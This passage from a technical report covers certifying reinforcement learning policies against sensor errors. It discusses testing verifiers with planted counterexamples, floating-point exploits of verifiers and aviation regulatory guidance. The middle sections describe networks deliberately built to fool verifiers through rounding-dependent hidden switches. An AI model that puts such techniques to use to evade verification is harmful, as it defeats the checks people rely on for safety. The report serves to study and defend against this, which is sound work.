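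If an attack result falls below the certified 120 and chance can't explain it, an assumption or the code is wrong. Suppose returns have a standard deviation of 50 across episodes, and an attack produces an average of 112. Over 100 episodes the standard error is 5, so a shortfall of 8 could easily be chance. Over 2,500 episodes the standard error is 1, and the certificate is almost certainly wrong. If the certificate covers every episode instead of the average, a single episode below 120 refutes it. If it holds with only 95% confidence, the designer should also recompute it from new samples, because it may be one of the few that fail by chance.

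Comparing an attack with a certificate is valid only if both concern the same policy, radius, norm, starting states and number of steps. CAROL's full-episode rewards under attack can't refute its certified rewards or give an upper bound on the worst-case reward at the certified radius, because the attack used a radius more than ten times as large.

Passing this test doesn't prove that the certificate is right. If the true worst case were 90 but a bug produced the figure of 120, an attack that reached only 180 would not expose the error.

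### Testing a verifier on known failures

This problem has already misled people who build verifiers. The 2023 verification competition included a set of problems about vision transformers, a type of image network, and no participant had found a counterexample for any of them. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the program Marabou reported proving every property in the set. The result later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

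Zhou and colleagues therefore built test problems with known answers. They pick a random point inside the perturbation set and train a network to misclassify it, while using adversarial training to make the network resist attacks elsewhere in the set. These goals conflict because a large error at the chosen point also helps guide nearby attacks to it, so they train for only a small error there. They also reuse attacks from recent rounds in each training step, because a network that learns to resist a new attack tends to lose its resistance to older ones. Finally, they run a stronger attack and discard every problem whose chosen point it finds.

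The benchmark has 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples. Any program that reports a proof of a property with one of these counterexamples must contain an error, and the benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou. The developers of α,β-CROWN proposed a version of the benchmark for the 2025 competition. According to Kaulen and colleagues, every property in the competition set was false.

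A reviewer can ask for the same test on a policy. The designer trains a small policy that fails after one particular reading, hides that reading from ordinary attacks, and checks that the certification software doesn't approve the policy. Some verifiers also write out a proof that a separate program can check, so the reviewer doesn't have to trust the verifier's code. Zhou and colleagues note that this approach works only with the verifier it was built for.

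### Rounding errors and the network that actually runs

The proofs behind most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers. Computers store numbers to limited precision and round after each operation, so both the verifier and the network deviate slightly from that function.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used these deviations to produce false guarantees for image classifiers. They dimmed an image until the verifier MIPVerify could only just prove that no change within a small radius would alter its label. Then they used the verifier to find the image within that radius that was closest to being misclassified, and changed its pixels by random amounts of about two ten-millionths of their range until the running network misclassified an image still inside the region declared safe. Different implementations of the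 same network on a processor or graphics card round differently, so each needed its own search.

Requiring a small safety margin before accepting a proof would stop this particular attack if the margin exceeded the combined rounding error, but someone would have to prove that it did. Jia and Rinard argue that tuning a verifier's settings can't replace accounting for rounding accurately or conservatively in both the verifier and the deployed software. They also suggest using quantized networks, which avoid floating-point arithmetic.

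Even a verifier that handles its own rounding correctly may certify a network that computes different results when deployed. In double-precision arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ evaluated from left to right gives 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid sums like this in a digit classifier and used the result to switch its behavior. One of their networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, run on a graphics card, classified 0.11% correctly when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them ten at a time.

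Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers. All eight missed the switch that depended on precision and the hardest of the three switches that depended on the order of addition. Using more digits in the verifier wouldn't help, because the verifier would then describe the ideal network even more exactly. For interval bounds, the guarantee extends to the running network if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding rule and order of operations as that network. That requires a fixed order, which graphics cards often don't provide.

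These networks were built to deceive, so the danger is greatest when a policy comes from an untrusted supplier. In an honestly trained policy, rounding should matter mainly when two actions are almost tied. If their Q-values differ by a ten-millionth, the policy may turn left on one computer and right on another. The episodes that follow can be completely different even though the Q-values are nearly equal. A certificate that depends on having simulated every possible action sequence could then miss the one that occurs.

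### When the deployed system differs from the certified one

Retraining a policy on new data, storing its weights with fewer bits, or cropping its camera image differently produces a new function, and the old proof doesn't apply to it. With smoothing, the added noise is part of the certified policy, so the guarantee no longer holds if an engineer turns the noise off because the agent performs better without it. The certificate for CROP's averaged policy also has to be recomputed if someone cuts the number of noisy copies to make the policy faster. A reviewer should ask for a record that identifies the weights, preprocessing, random settings and hardware, and compare it with what is running.

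Sensor errors may also exceed the assumed limit once the system is in use. Two sensors that measure the same quantity offer a partial check. If each is within half a metre of the truth, their readings can differ by at most a metre, so a larger difference proves that at least one has exceeded the limit. The check can miss errors that affect both sensors, since fog or glare could cause similar errors in each and leave their readings close together.

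A certificate computed in a simulator also depends on how well the simulator matches the world. The lane controller from the earlier example steers back by half the measured distance, and it stays within 0.1 of the centre when reading errors are at most 0.1. Suppose wind on a real road pushes the vehicle sideways by up to 0.05 at each step. The largest distance r then satisfies r = 0.5r + 0.05 + 0.05, which gives 0.2, twice the certified limit. The designer can get a correct certificate by including the wind as another bounded input, but only after measuring the wind. CAROL's allowance for model error covers the difference between its learned model and the MuJoCo simulator, so the difference between MuJoCo and a physical robot would need a separate allowance.

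Ordinary runs of the real system are a simple way to test all these assumptions together. Normal conditions can't be worse than the worst case, so if the policy with a certified average of 120 averages only 110 on the real robot with no attacker present, over enough runs to rule out chance, something in the certificate doesn't match the real system. An average of 195 would be reassuring about normal operation but wouldn't test the worst case.

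### Use outside simulation

No deployed system appears to rely on a worst-case certificate for a reinforcement learning policy. The main experiments on CARRL, CAROL, policy smoothing and CROP took place in simulations or games.

The closest work in aviation concerns the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks. Researchers trained these networks to reproduce a large table of scores for turn advisories, so the networks did not learn by trial and error. Verifiers can now prove or disprove benchmark properties of the scores at one moment, over a region of possible aircraft positions and speeds. These results don't establish that two aircraft will stay apart if they follow the advice for a whole encounter with faulty sensors, and they don't amount to approval for use in flight.

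To support a certificate with a flight or robot trial, researchers would need to check the perturbation set against recorded true states and compare the measured returns with the certified minimum. Finishing without an accident would not be enough. The trial would be more informative if they also deliberately corrupted readings by amounts within the radius, though on a real aircraft they would need a safe way to take back control.

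### What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems into levels by how much they do without a person. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems can act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. The second issue of EASA's concept paper on AI, published in March 2024, gives guidance for machine learning at Levels 1 and 2.

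In November 2025, EASA followed this with a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning but not reinforcement learning. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the agency plans to add reinforcement learning in future and to issue a second proposal in 2026 that would bring the framework into the rules for each area of aviation.

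Reinforcement learning appears in the draft third issue of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) released in June and opened for comment until 12 August. The draft also covers Level 3, which would include a learned controller flying without supervision, but it is not binding. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft's opening chapters, quotes it as saying that it "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance". The post also reports that EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system. The agency instead wants developers to declare the conditions in which the system may operate and to manage the remaining uncertainty.

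The agency's current expectations are clearest in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. EASA (2026) calls for robustness testing, verification, control over system changes, and monitoring after deployment. It suggests asking applicants whether their evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how they verified the model's robustness. A worst-case certificate could help answer both questions for sensor errors within its radius. It would not help with other questions EASA suggests, such as whether the training data are representative, or how the operator would notice performance getting worse.

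None of this requires a worst-case proof. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* doesn't prescribe a method, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools developers should use to meet EASA's objectives for defining a model's operating conditions. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration has chosen to learn from individual applications before writing general guidance, so an applicant would have to agree with it on suitable evidence case by case.

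Under one of EASA's principles, an AI-based tool should pass a qualification suited to the risk if a safety-related activity relies on its output and nobody checks that output independently. Most verifiers aren't AI-based, but the reasoning applies equally to them. An applicant who offers a certificate as evidence should expect to show either that the verifier is trustworthy or that a separate program has checked its proof.
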